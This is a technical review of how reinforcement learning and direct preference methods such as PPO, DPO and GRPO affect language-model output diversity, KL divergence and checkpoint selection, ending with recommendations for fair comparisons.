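Kirk and colleagues plotted KL during training for their main PPO model, and the standard formula gives an approximate KL for best-of-16. One could therefore plot diversity against KL for both, but only across-input diversity and only one point per method. Kirk and colleagues also drew the best-of-16 candidates at temperature 0.7, so the formula gives KL from that sharper distribution, not from the supervised model at temperature 1.

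Measuring KL would have required little extra work, because the 8,000 summaries collected to score a model's diversity could also be used to estimate its KL. This would give one pair of diversity and KL values per model.

An equal-KL comparison needs a curve for each method, like those Brown and colleagues traced for PPO and KLQ. Tracing such curves for PPO and DPO, with 16 samples per prompt, would show each method's output diversity and reward at the same KL, such as 5 nats.

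## Fresh samples versus a fixed dataset

PPO and DPO can produce different models despite their shared optimum because they learn from different outputs. If training makes some new output common, PPO soon samples and scores it. Offline DPO computes its loss only on the outputs in the dataset, so the new output doesn't change the loss.

### Outputs missing from the dataset

Suppose the reference model produces A and B 45 per cent of the time each and C 10 per cent of the time. The dataset contains only pairs in which people preferred A to B. DPO could lead to either of these models:

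| | Reference model | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (preferred) | 45% | 81.8% | 9.0% |
| B (rejected) | 45% | 8.2% | 0.9% |
| C (not in the dataset) | 10% | 10.0% | 90.1% |
| DPO loss at β = 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| KL (nats) | 0 | 0.35 | 1.80 |

Both trained models produce A ten times as often as B, so their DPO losses are the same. But the second model has moved most of its probability to C, which was not in any comparison, and its KL is about five times the first model's.

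If PPO started a round from the second model, nine in ten of its samples would be C. The reward model would score each sample, and the KL penalty at β = 0.1 would subtract 0.22 from the score of each C. If C is a poor output, the low score and the penalty together make it rarer. PPO can still make C more common if the reward model wrongly rates it highly, but the penalty grows as C's probability rises.

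This drift can lower diversity or raise it. If C is a single output, the entropy is 0.35 nats for the second model, 0.60 for the first model and 0.95 for the reference model. If C stands for a thousand equally likely outputs, the second model's entropy is 6.6 nats and the reference model's is 1.6. The loss and the KL are the same in both cases. For real prompts, nearly all possible answers are missing from the dataset, so the preference pairs alone don't determine how varied a DPO model's outputs will be.

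*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem in terms of coverage. The reference model covers another model if no output is vastly more likely under the other model than under the reference. DPO is guaranteed to get close to the optimum only if the reference model covers every model that training could produce. For reinforcement learning, the reference model only has to cover models within a certain KL divergence of itself, which is a weaker condition.

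Their proof for DPO also uses three outputs, of which the reference model can produce only two. Suppose DPO learns rewards for those two that are only 0.01 too low. With β at 0.1, each then has about 90 per cent of its optimal probability, and the missing 10 per cent goes to the third output, which makes the KL infinite. Real language models give every output some probability, so their KL stays finite. But if the third output had a reference probability of 10⁻²⁰, it would still add about 4 nats to the KL.

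In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty limits how far the optimal policy can move from the reference model. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, moving away from the reference model can raise the reward by at most 2R, so the optimal policy's KL can't exceed 2R/β, where β is the penalty coefficient. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20 nats. This is too high to matter in many experiments, and there is no limit when β is zero.

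Song and colleagues also tested a remedy, HyPO, which adds a KL penalty to DPO and measures it on fresh samples from the model. The samples need no labels, so HyPO learns from the same preferences as DPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, with three random seeds per method, the results were as follows:

| Model | Method | KL (nats) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 44.9 | 42.2 |
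| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 27.1 | 46.4 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 69.0 | 44.4 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 49.0 | 50.5 |

The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the larger DPO model had drifted by at least 1.3 nats per token. HyPO won more comparisons at lower KL, which suggests that some of DPO's drift didn't improve quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) similarly hypothesises that offline methods waste KL because they apply their penalty only to data that the current model didn't generate. Song and colleagues compared reward, KL and win rate, but not diversity.

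Moving towards outputs outside the dataset can also be useful. In another of their examples, three outputs are evenly spaced along a line, and the model can only tilt its probabilities towards one end. Suppose all three start equally likely and people prefer the second output to the first. A tilt that makes the second 2.7 times as likely as the first also makes the third 2.7 times as likely as the second, so the probabilities become 9, 24 and 67 per cent. The second output is now less likely than it was at the start, but if quality rises along the line, the model has correctly shifted towards a better output that was not in its data.

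### Why preferred outputs lose probability

DPO training commonly lowers the probability of preferred outputs. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and they produced it by training on a single prompt. The models had to say in one word whether they agreed with a statement. After some supervised fine-tuning, the researchers trained each model with DPO on one prompt, with one preferred word and one rejected word, and repeated this for ten prompts. The preferred word's probability fell by 0.21 to 0.96 on average, depending on the model and the pair of words.

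For example, when Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, and variants such as "yes" became more likely. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely. This happens because DPO moves the model along the difference between the vectors that represent the preferred and rejected words. "No" and "Never" share much of their meaning, so subtracting one vector from the other removes the shared part, and the remainder can point towards words with an unrelated or opposite meaning.

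The same can happen with whole answers. Razin and colleagues used preference training to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Removing the training pairs whose two answers had the most similar internal representations largely prevented the drop.

Displacement has no fixed effect on diversity. A model that spreads its answers over "Yes", "yes" and "YES" has more entropy but still gives only one answer. Displacement can also occur without a fixed dataset, since the theory and experiments of Razin and colleagues also cover pairs sampled from the model itself. This suggests that the loss is a cause.

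A related effect, known as squeezing, does reduce diversity. Suppose a model gives four outputs probabilities of 60, 30, 9.9 and 0.1 per cent, and the last is the rejected one. A gradient step that lowers its log probability reduces its raw score and raises each of the other scores in proportion to that output's probability. With a step size of 1, the probabilities become 68, 25, 6.8 and 0.02 per cent. Lowering the probability of an output that the model hardly ever produced has made the most common one more dominant, although nobody preferred it. In a real network the outputs share weights, so the shift would follow this pattern less exactly.

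A fixed dataset makes squeezing worse because the rejected output keeps appearing in training, however unlikely the model has become to produce it. At a small β, the preference pair also keeps much of its weight in the gradient long after the model has learned to rank it correctly. An online method would sample an output with a probability of 0.1 per cent only about once in a thousand draws, so it would seldom push that output down.

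β gives little protection when the preferences look certain. If 80 per cent of people prefer A to B, the DPO loss is lowest at a finite gap between the two log ratios, 13.9 at β = 0.1 and 1.39 at β = 1. If everyone prefers A, as in the film-review pairs, every β leads to the same end point, at which B has no probability relative to A. Most datasets contain one label per pair, so a model that can fit each pair separately treats every preference as unanimous. β then affects mainly how fast the model gets there.

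PPO avoids this as long as the reward model's scores are bounded, because the KL penalty eventually outweighs any gain in reward. IPO, a variant of DPO that Azar and colleagues introduced, avoids it by replacing the logistic loss with a squared loss, which is lowest at a finite gap and rises if the model overshoots that gap.

### Forward KL and reverse KL

Another explanation assumes that the model π can't fit the optimal policy π\* exactly. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* that DPO then reduces the forward KL, KL(π\*‖π), while reinforcement learning reduces the reverse KL, KL(π‖π\*). They generalise DPO from pairs to sets of K samples from the reference model, and replace the single winner with a target probability for each sample that rises with its reward. As K grows, the gradient of this loss approaches that of the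 forward KL.

Ji and colleagues doubt that a language model can represent the optimum, because the model chooses tokens one at a time, while the formula for the optimum scores whole outputs.

For example, suppose the optimum writes "red rose" and "blue sky" half the time each, but the model has to pick its two words independently. Forward KL is lowest when each word has the right frequency. The model then also writes "red sky" and "blue rose", and each of the four phrases appears 25 per cent of the time. Reverse KL is lowest when the model always writes "red rose" or always writes "blue sky". On this account, DPO should produce more variety and more bad outputs than PPO.

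This doesn't settle which method is more varied at equal KL from the reference model, because the more varied model may simply have moved less from it. If the reference model already wrote all four phrases equally often, the forward solution would be the reference model itself, with a KL of zero, while the reverse solution would have a KL of 1.39 nats.

Ji and colleagues designed EXO to minimise the reverse KL without reinforcement learning. On the film-review task, EXO earned more reward than DPO and PPO at the same KL. Their generalised DPO did better with four samples per prompt than with two, but got worse with eight, which they took as a sign that it was minimising the forward KL. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred EXO's output to the supervised model's 83 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for DPO. EXO and DPO learned from the same fixed preference data, so the choice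 of loss can matter a lot even without fresh samples.

"Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment" discusses diversity but reports only indirect evidence of it. For one film-review opening, it estimates how likely 256 continuations sampled from the reference model are under DPO, EXO and the optimal policy. DPO gave too much probability to continuations that were rare under the reference model. At equal KL, a model whose outputs are less likely under the reference model has higher entropy, so this result hints that DPO would produce more varied outputs. But the plot covers only one prompt, and the models compared need not have had the same KL.

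The theorem also applies to a loss with many samples and graded targets, whereas ordinary DPO compares two samples and labels one the winner. When preferences are nearly unanimous, ordinary DPO's target distribution may be much narrower than the intended optimum, so its outputs would have little variety even if it covered that target well.

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) tests the direction of KL more cleanly because it uses fresh samples throughout training. The target distribution keeps only the starting model's correct answers, in their original proportions. A parameter α interpolates the training loss between forward KL at 0 and reverse KL at 1. The method was tested on formal proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check.

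Models trained with a low α solved the most theorems when given 256 attempts at each, while those trained with a high α were the most likely to succeed on a single attempt. Ji and colleagues predict this trade-off, and the source of the data can't explain it because only α varied. GX-Chen and colleagues argued that direction matters little for a model flexible enough to match its target, but these results suggest that trained models aren't that flexible. However, the experiment measured how many theorems the models could prove, not how different the proofs were, and it did not equalise KL from the starting model.

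### Online and offline training at equal KL

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares offline and online training using the same loss, IPO, and changing only the data. The offline version learned from a fixed set of pairs, while the online version sampled two outputs from the current model at each step and used a preference model to pick the better one.

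The researchers used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judges to label the fixed dataset and evaluate the final results. The online runs used a smaller preference model fitted to the same labels, so both kinds of training drew on the same preferences. The models being trained had 770 million parameters. At many checkpoints, the researchers measured their KL divergence and their win rate against a strong baseline on 2,048 prompts.

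Online training generally had a higher win rate than offline training at equal KL on all four datasets, and its peak win rate was also higher. The advantage was largest for summarisation and helpful dialogue. The setup favoured offline training, because the researchers pooled offline runs with several learning rates, values of β and training lengths, but used a single setting for online training.

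They then tested whether online training did better because it sees a wider range of outputs. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the order, and trained offline on the result. Training on these pairs in their original order would reproduce the online run exactly. Training on the shuffled pairs did little better than training on the ordinary fixed dataset, except on chatbot conversations. Using outputs from a highly trained model didn't help either, and win rates stayed low. Offline training worked best when at least one output in each pair came from the starting model. The important factor seems to be whether the pairs resemble what the model currently produces.

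Replacing IPO with a loss that only raises the probability of the winning output changed the result. Online training still beat the fixed dataset on two of three tasks, but training on the shuffled data now did about as well as online training. Stale data may therefore hurt performance mainly when the loss also lowers the probability of some outputs, which would fit the squeezing effect. In the IPO runs, the winning outputs in the fixed dataset became less likely under both online and offline training, but more so offline.

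Tang and colleagues did not run PPO. They compared quality and KL, and found that the offline models were further from the optimum than they needed to be at a given KL. They did not compare the variety of the outputs, so the offline models may have been more or less varied than the online ones.

Tang and colleagues report that Tajwar and colleagues found no clear advantage for online training when the highest-reward outputs already lay within the range of the offline data. This agrees with the coverage theory, since there is less to find elsewhere when the dataset already includes the best outputs. Song and colleagues cite the same work as concluding that combining fresh samples with a loss that contrasts good outputs with bad ones works best.

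### Online DPO

Online DPO is the most direct test of whether DPO differs from reinforcement learning because of its loss or its data. It keeps the DPO loss but builds each pair from the current model's own outputs. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares online DPO with offline DPO and GRPO. It also tests semi-online versions, in which the model generating the outputs receives the latest weights only every few steps.

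All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and each DPO pair consisted of a correct and an incorrect solution. For general instructions, a reward model scored the answers, and each pair consisted of the best and the worst. The researchers trained separate models for the two tasks:

| Training | Accuracy on Math500 (%) | Win rate on AlpacaEval, GPT-4o as judge (%) |
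|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 |
| Semi-online DPO, new weights every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 |

DPO matched GRPO once it trained on fresh data. Updating the generator every ten steps gave most of the gain. Tang and colleagues similarly found that slightly shuffled online data worked as well as data in the original order. The source of the data therefore affected quality more than the choice between these two losses.

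The evidence on diversity is limited to entropy. On mathematics, the average entropy of the next-token distribution fell substantially with GRPO, online DPO and semi-online DPO, although average output length stayed stable. Entropy fell less on general instructions. A loss combining DPO and GRPO terms didn't noticeably change reward or entropy. The DPO loss therefore doesn't seem to prevent entropy from falling by itself when the data is fresh.

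Offline DPO showed no such fall, but this is weak evidence that its outputs stayed diverse. Lanchantin and colleagues computed entropy on the sampled outputs used for training, which in the offline runs came from the starting model. A model can remain uncertain about text it would no longer write after becoming very sure about the text it does write. A fair comparison would require new samples from the trained offline model.

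They did not match KL between the methods either. In some DPO runs, they periodically replaced the reference model with a recent checkpoint. The DPO penalty then kept the model close to that checkpoint but let it move gradually away from the original. Two models with similar accuracy and entropy could therefore have had quite different KL.

### Different losses on fresh samples

When two methods both train on fresh samples, a difference in diversity must come from something else, such as the loss. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) compared two such methods. RAFT samples several answers per prompt and fine-tunes the model on the best one. RLOO, a simple reinforcement learning method based on the older REINFORCE algorithm, uses all the answers. It raises the probability of each answer that scores above the average of the others and lowers the probability of the rest.

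At β = 0.1, on HH dialogues with a Pythia model, RLOO and RAFT ended at equal KL and RLOO earned more reward. With a stronger penalty, RAFT had both lower reward and higher KL. The diversity scores come from a different model, Llama-7B, on the same dialogues:

| Method | Tokens per answer | Share of distinct word pairs | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 samples | 60.6 | 0.43 | 64.1 |
| RAFT, 4 samples | 62.4 | 0.43 | 63.3 |
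| RLOO, 2 samples | 58.6 | 0.44 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, 2 samples | 52.8 | 0.47 | 58.4 |
| PPO | 16.5 | 0.60 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 104.4 | 0.39 | 61.9 |

With four samples, RLOO and RAFT produced answers of similar length with the same share of distinct word pairs. PPO's answers were less than a sixth as long as DPO's, and short texts repeat fewer words, which could partly explain why PPO looks far more varied. The researchers also generated test answers at temperature 0 by default, and scores from those answers can't measure how much answers to the same input vary.

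Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, did find a difference between losses. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 1,500 school mathematics problems, either with GRPO or by fine-tuning on the shortest of the model's own correct solutions. They used three random seeds per method and sampled 32 solutions to each of 100 test problems at temperature 1.

GRPO reduced the average next-token entropy by 0.055 nats and the number of different final answers per problem by 1.3. Fine-tuning raised the entropy by 0.028 nats and the number of different answers by 0.56. These changes had the same direction in every run. Adding a KL penalty to the fine-tuning hardly changed its results.

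Part of the difference in final answers reflects accuracy. Each problem has one correct answer, so a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different answers. On a single attempt, GRPO solved 63 per cent of problems, while the fine-tuned model solved 57 per cent, slightly fewer than the starting model. Among correct solutions alone, the share of distinct three-word runs was 0.44 for GRPO and 0.51 for fine-tuning. Most of this gap remained when all solutions were cut to the same length. GRPO also had about 11 per cent more correct solutions to pool for each problem, which gives phrases more chances to recur and may explain some of the remaining gap.

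GRPO had no KL penalty in these runs, and the researchers did not match KL. GRPO may have moved much further from the starting model, which would partly explain both its higher accuracy and its lower diversity. GRPO also does not always lower entropy. Rath and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues (2026), who found that it raised token entropy in two reasoning models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, predict from theory how different losses should affect the balance between correct solutions. They treat training as a continuous flow of probability and follow the ratio between two correct solutions, a and b. For STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions, the ratio changes as

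$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_a}{p_b} = \frac{p_a - p_b}{\rho}$$

where ρ is the total probability of all correct solutions. If a starts out more likely than b, the right-hand side is positive, so a's lead keeps growing until it crowds out b.

For GRPO the right-hand side is zero because both solutions earn the same reward. If solution a starts at 30 per cent and solution b at 10 per cent, the ratio should stay at 3 to 1 while both become more common. But each batch contains slightly too many of one solution or the other, and these errors accumulate because nothing restores the ratio. If nothing else intervenes, this drift eventually leaves only one solution, which would be a in three runs out of four. This could explain the collapse in GX-Chen and colleagues' digit experiment.

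For DPO, the theory predicts that the ratio moves towards 1. The loss pushes a correct solution's probability up less when it is already high, so the rarer solution catches up. However, the paper's formula depends only on the current probabilities, while the standard DPO loss compares them with the reference model's. Under the standard loss, the push should weaken as a solution's probability rises relative to the reference model's. That would preserve the original ratio of 3 to 1, as the shared optimum does, with less drift than under GRPO.

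The available experiments don't clearly confirm these predictions. Fine-tuning on correct solutions should narrow a model's outputs the most, but in the runs by Rath and colleagues it raised entropy. That increase could come from wrong answers, which the theory doesn't cover, and 187 training steps may be too few for one solution to dominate. In the summarisation study by Karouzos and colleagues, GRPO's outputs were at least as varied as DPO's in all four settings, but the study used offline DPO, and summaries aren't simply right or wrong.

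Lanchantin and colleagues compared online DPO with GRPO on mathematics, which is closer to what the theory describes. Next-token entropy declined similarly with both methods. But entropy can fall because wrong answers disappear, even if the correct solutions stay perfectly balanced, so this result is compatible with either prediction.

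## Which checkpoint is compared

A training run produces a series of checkpoints, each with its own reward, KL and diversity. In the mathematics runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, entropy fell during training, so how diverse a model's outputs looked depended partly on when training stopped. A comparison of one PPO model with one DPO model uses one checkpoint from each run, and choosing different checkpoints can reverse the result.

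### Four rules for choosing

Researchers can compare each run's final checkpoint, the one with the highest reward on validation prompts, or the one at a fixed KL. If they have several runs per method, they can also search all of a method's runs for the highest reward at each KL, which traces the reward–KL frontier. In the invented figures below, methods A and B each have a default run and a second run with a different β.

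| Run | Checkpoint | KL (nats) | Validation reward | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, default | Early | 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| A, default | Middle | 6 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| A, default | Final | 15 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| A, second | Final | 6 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| B, default | Early | 3 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| B, default | Middle | 6 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| B, default | Final | 9 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| B, second | Final | 6 | 0.78 | 0.29 |

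The more varied method changes with every rule:

| Rule (invented data) | Diversity of A | Diversity of B | More varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final checkpoint of the default run | 0.12 | 0.26 | B |
| Highest validation reward | 0.33 | 0.26 | A |
| KL of 6 in the default run | 0.33 | 0.35 | B |
| Highest reward at a KL of 6 in any run | 0.33 | 0.29 | A |

Comparing final checkpoints mixes the effects of method and training length, and A has trained for too long. Choosing checkpoints by validation reward is closer to what a developer would do before releasing a model, but it leaves A at a KL divergence of 6 nats and B at 9.

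Only the last two rules equalise KL. In the default runs, B is slightly more varied at 6 nats but has lower reward. Searching both runs raises B's reward from 0.72 to 0.78 and lowers its diversity from 0.35 to 0.29. This happens whenever runs with higher reward are also less varied.

Choosing the highest reward also favours whichever method had more runs. Suppose the rewards of a method's runs at a given KL are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. On average, the best of two runs will exceed the method's mean by 0.03, and the best of ten by 0.08. Best-of-n has no checkpoints, but choosing n is the equivalent of choosing a checkpoint.

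### Early peaks in DPO runs

The final checkpoint is a particularly risky choice for DPO. In their 2024 scaling-law study, Rafailov and colleagues trained DPO, IPO and SLiC models on about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries and used GPT-4 to compare each model's summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. Runs with a small β, which allows a larger KL divergence, did best after a quarter of an epoch and got worse as KL kept rising. A quarter of an epoch was about 180 steps, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150.

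The peak did not sit at one KL. The 1-billion-parameter model began to deteriorate almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The paper plots these peaks without stating their KL values, but it does fit a curve to them, using a formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

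Here a and b are fitted constants. The curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1 and returns to its starting level at a KL e² (about 7.4) times as large. By this formula, a run that peaked at 5 nats would lose its whole gain by 37 nats. For comparison, the DPO models that Song and colleagues trained on Reddit summaries ended at 45 and 69 nats. Gao and colleagues report that best-of-n follows a different form of curve, so a KL that is safe for one method may not be safe for another.

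The position of a peak is uncertain. Rafailov and colleagues saved four intermediate checkpoints per run and evaluated each on 256 prompts, so a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The peak's position can also differ between datasets. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025), a DPO run on UltraFeedback, evaluated every 2,000 steps, performed best after about 64 per cent of the data.

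DPO's peak in quality is hard to find by validation because DPO has no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues found that neither of the obvious substitutes, its loss on held-out pairs and how often it ranks the preferred output higher, had a strong relationship with win rate. With PPO, the reward model's score can keep rising after true quality has begun to fall, so choosing by that score favours late checkpoints. Using an independent judge of quality for both methods would avoid both problems.

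The 2024 study measured win rate and KL but not diversity, so its results don't show how much diversity a DPO model loses between its peak and the end of training. The study also did not train PPO models.

### Diversity along a DPO run

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tracked diversity during training. They trained the 7 and 35 billion parameter versions of Cohere's Command R using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss similar to SLiC's. They used a reward model to compare the answers with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and other chat models. To estimate per-input diversity, they measured the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which takes little computation. They measured diversity across inputs with expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD).

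Making the preferred answers more likely did not reliably improve quality. In the DPO and IPO runs, the probability of those answers fell, while the entropy and quality of the model's answers at first rose. Entropy then fell, often from about the point where quality peaked. EAD kept rising, so a late checkpoint could look more varied than an earlier one across inputs but less varied within each input.

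The paper's explanation for why entropy rises and then falls is that training first evens out the token probabilities and then overshoots. Suppose the token in the preferred answer starts at 80 per cent probability and the only alternative at 20. Lowering the preferred token to 50 per cent raises entropy from 0.50 to 0.69 nats. Lowering it further, to 20 per cent, brings entropy back to 0.50, but the model now mostly produces the alternative. The first and last checkpoints therefore have the same entropy but are 0.83 nats apart in KL.

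The hinge-loss runs didn't show this turn. Their top-ten entropy kept rising while the ten tokens' combined probability fell, so the models increasingly sampled tokens from outside the top ten. Quality fell in these runs too. Entropy alone would not have revealed the problem, so Shi and colleagues propose monitoring both quantities and stopping training early when either indicates trouble.

That may be good advice for training, but it can bias a comparison. If researchers stop DPO near its highest entropy and choose PPO's checkpoint by reward, they have selected only the DPO model for variety. Shi and colleagues did not train PPO models or equalise KL, so their curves don't show how the two methods would compare under the same rule for choosing checkpoints.

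Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, used different rules to choose their PPO and online DPO checkpoints. They trained small SmolLM2 models with each method to continue the prompt "The". With enough training, the models from both methods repeated a few nearly identical high-reward sentences, so the checkpoint with the highest reward was a poor choice. For PPO, they chose a checkpoint with high average reward from just before the spread of rewards dropped sharply. For DPO, they chose the checkpoint with the largest reward gap between preferred and rejected outputs, since that gap shrinks once all the outputs are alike.

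Cha and Cho asked whether preference training should come before or after distillation, the copying of a large model into a smaller one. Choosing checkpoints by a separate rule for each algorithm does no obvious harm there, but a comparison of PPO's diversity with DPO's would need one rule for both. The spread of rewards is also an imperfect sign of lost diversity, because ten quite different stories have no spread if they all earn the maximum reward.

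### PPO can pass the same KL twice

Comparing runs at a fixed KL assumes that each run has exactly one checkpoint at that KL. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) found a PPO run that breaks this assumption. They trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews. Standard PPO receives the reward model's score only at the end of each review, while their version spreads the score over the tokens according to the reward model's attention weights.

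On a plot of reward against KL, Chan and colleagues' version of PPO moved fairly steadily towards higher reward and higher KL. Standard PPO followed a hook-shaped path, with KL climbing too far and then falling as training converged. They warn that stopping at a target KL may end training too early on such a path.

Suppose a run's KL divergence reaches 6 nats once while rising, with a reward of 5, and again while falling, with a reward of 7. The two checkpoints can also differ in entropy. Chan and colleagues did not measure diversity, so we don't know which checkpoint's outputs would be more varied. "PPO at 6 nats" could refer to either checkpoint, so researchers need to say which one they used or show both.

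### Overtraining on verifiable tasks

The harm from stopping training late is clearest where a program can check the answers. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model for correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through about 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each problem per pass.

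Between passes 5 and 20, the last three-quarters of training, success on the training problems rose from 69 to 77 per cent, while accuracy on validation problems stayed at about 72 per cent. On two harder benchmarks, average accuracy with a single attempt rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent. The share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to updates on problems that the model already solves often. If a model solves a problem with probability p, it solves it at least once in 256 attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)²⁵⁶. This is 92 per cent at p = 1 per cent, and practically 100 per cent at one success in eight. More training on such a problem can barely raise the 256-attempt score, but it still shifts probability towards the solutions that the model samples most often. By the end of the run, problems that the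 model solved in seven or eight of its eight attempts made up 64 per cent of the total, up from 16 per cent.

An experiment supports the explanation. When the researchers updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, its 256-attempt score on the harder benchmarks rose above the starting model's. Updating only on problems with more successes tended to lower that score. Ordinary training also enabled the model to solve some new problems, but it stopped solving a larger number that it could solve before.

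Their remedy, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), weights each problem by how much a higher success rate would still help. With the setting they used, the formula gives a weight of 6.0 to a problem with no success in eight attempts, 2.1 after one success, 0.7 after two and 0.2 after three. Problems with four or more successes drop out of the update. They combined BBG with W-RF, an existing method that gives correct answers less weight than incorrect ones. The table compares BBG with W-RF stopped at different times:

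| Training | OlympiadBench, 1 attempt (%) | OlympiadBench, 256 attempts (%) | MinervaMath, 1 attempt (%) | MinervaMath, 256 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.5 | 78.5 | 24.4 | 80.9 |
| W-RF, 5 passes | 36.3 | 77.4 | 36.0 | 79.4 |
| W-RF, 10 passes | 37.3 | 74.9 | 37.6 | 78.3 |
| W-RF, 20 passes | 38.5 | 73.7 | 38.9 | 77.9 |
| BBG with W-RF | 37.1 | 78.5 | 37.1 | 81.1 |

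The three W-RF rows use the same method, yet the 256-attempt score on OlympiadBench differs by 3.7 points between the first and the last. Someone comparing two algorithms stopped at different times could easily attribute a gap of this size to the algorithms themselves. BBG kept the starting model's 256-attempt scores but did worse than GRPO with a single attempt, scoring 37.1 per cent on OlympiadBench against GRPO's 39.6.

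This evidence is only indirect for comparing PPO with DPO. Success in 256 attempts depends on accuracy as well as on having many routes to a correct answer, and it doesn't measure how many different correct solutions a model finds. Chen and colleagues tested neither PPO nor DPO. They set the KL coefficient to zero and did not compare models at equal KL, so the later checkpoints may have lost variety simply because they had moved further from the starting model.

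### Interpolation, averages and seeds

Checkpoints rarely land exactly on the chosen KL, so researchers estimate diversity there by fitting a line or curve between checkpoints. Suppose a method's diversity is 0.40 at 4 nats and 0.10 at 8 nats. A straight line gives 0.25 at 6 nats. If diversity actually drops suddenly at 7 nats, the true value at 6 nats may be 0.38, and another method with a measured diversity of 0.30 at 6 nats would wrongly appear more diverse.

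Smooth curves carry the same risk. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) draws its reward–KL frontiers as second-order polynomials fitted to a sweep over β. Such a curve has only one bend, so it can't fit a plateau followed by a sudden drop, and it can't fit a hook at all. The paper's method, DAR, uses two KL penalties, and the paper's KL axis shows a weighted mix of them, so a point at 5 may not be 5 nats from the starting model.

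Averaging KL over prompts can hide a large difference in diversity even when every measurement is exact. Suppose that for each prompt the reference model picks evenly among 1,000 answers. Model A picks evenly among about 32 of them on every prompt, which is a KL of 3.45 nats. Model B still picks evenly among all 1,000 on half the prompts but always gives the same single answer to each of the others. Its KL is 0 on the first half and 6.9 on the second, which also averages 3.45. The two models have the same average entropy too, but two answers sampled for the same prompt are identical 3 per cent of the time for A and half the time for B.

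Measurement error also varies between prompts. Amini and colleagues found that Schulman's KL estimator was far noisier for individual film-review openings that were neutral or negative than for a positive one. A few prompts with noisy estimates can therefore shift a model's estimated average KL and change which checkpoint it is compared with.

Results also vary by chance between runs of the same set-up. Amini and colleagues repeated one reinforcement learning set-up five times with the usual estimate of the KL gradient, and both reward and KL varied widely. Chan and colleagues found that standard PPO failed more often when the reviews had to be longer, although the successful runs did about as well as runs with short reviews. An average over such runs is therefore not typical of either the successful runs or the failed ones.

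When Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to train a tiny network on a single preference pair, the results varied from run to run, and much of the probability ended up on a few outputs that weren't in the data.

Suppose semantic diversity varies between runs of the same method with a standard deviation of 0.05. With three runs per method, the difference between two methods' averages has a standard error of 0.04. Janiak and colleagues found gaps of roughly 0.02 to 0.04 between PPO and DPO, which would be indistinguishable from chance under that assumption.

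Pooling outputs from several runs can hide a collapse in diversity. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar expect random drift to decide which of several correct solutions survives under GRPO. If five runs settle on one solution and five on another, the pooled outputs are evenly split between the two, even though each model produces only one. Diversity has to be calculated within each run and then averaged across runs.

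### What a fair comparison should report

Researchers should choose the rule for selecting checkpoints before they look at diversity, apply it to both methods, and select checkpoints on different prompts from those used for the final scores. They should give each method a similar number of runs and amount of tuning. For every run, including failed ones, they should publish the full sequence of reward, KL and diversity values in training order, so that readers can apply a different rule and check whether the ranking changes.

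At each KL, a comparison should report the range of diversity among all checkpoints with nearly the same reward, not only the diversity of the highest-reward checkpoint. This range would show whether a method's diversity is stable or depends on which checkpoint is selected. KL, reward and diversity should be measured on the same prompts at the same sampling temperature. The comparison should also name the KL estimator and report the spread of KL across prompts. An independent judge should score the quality of each method's outputs.

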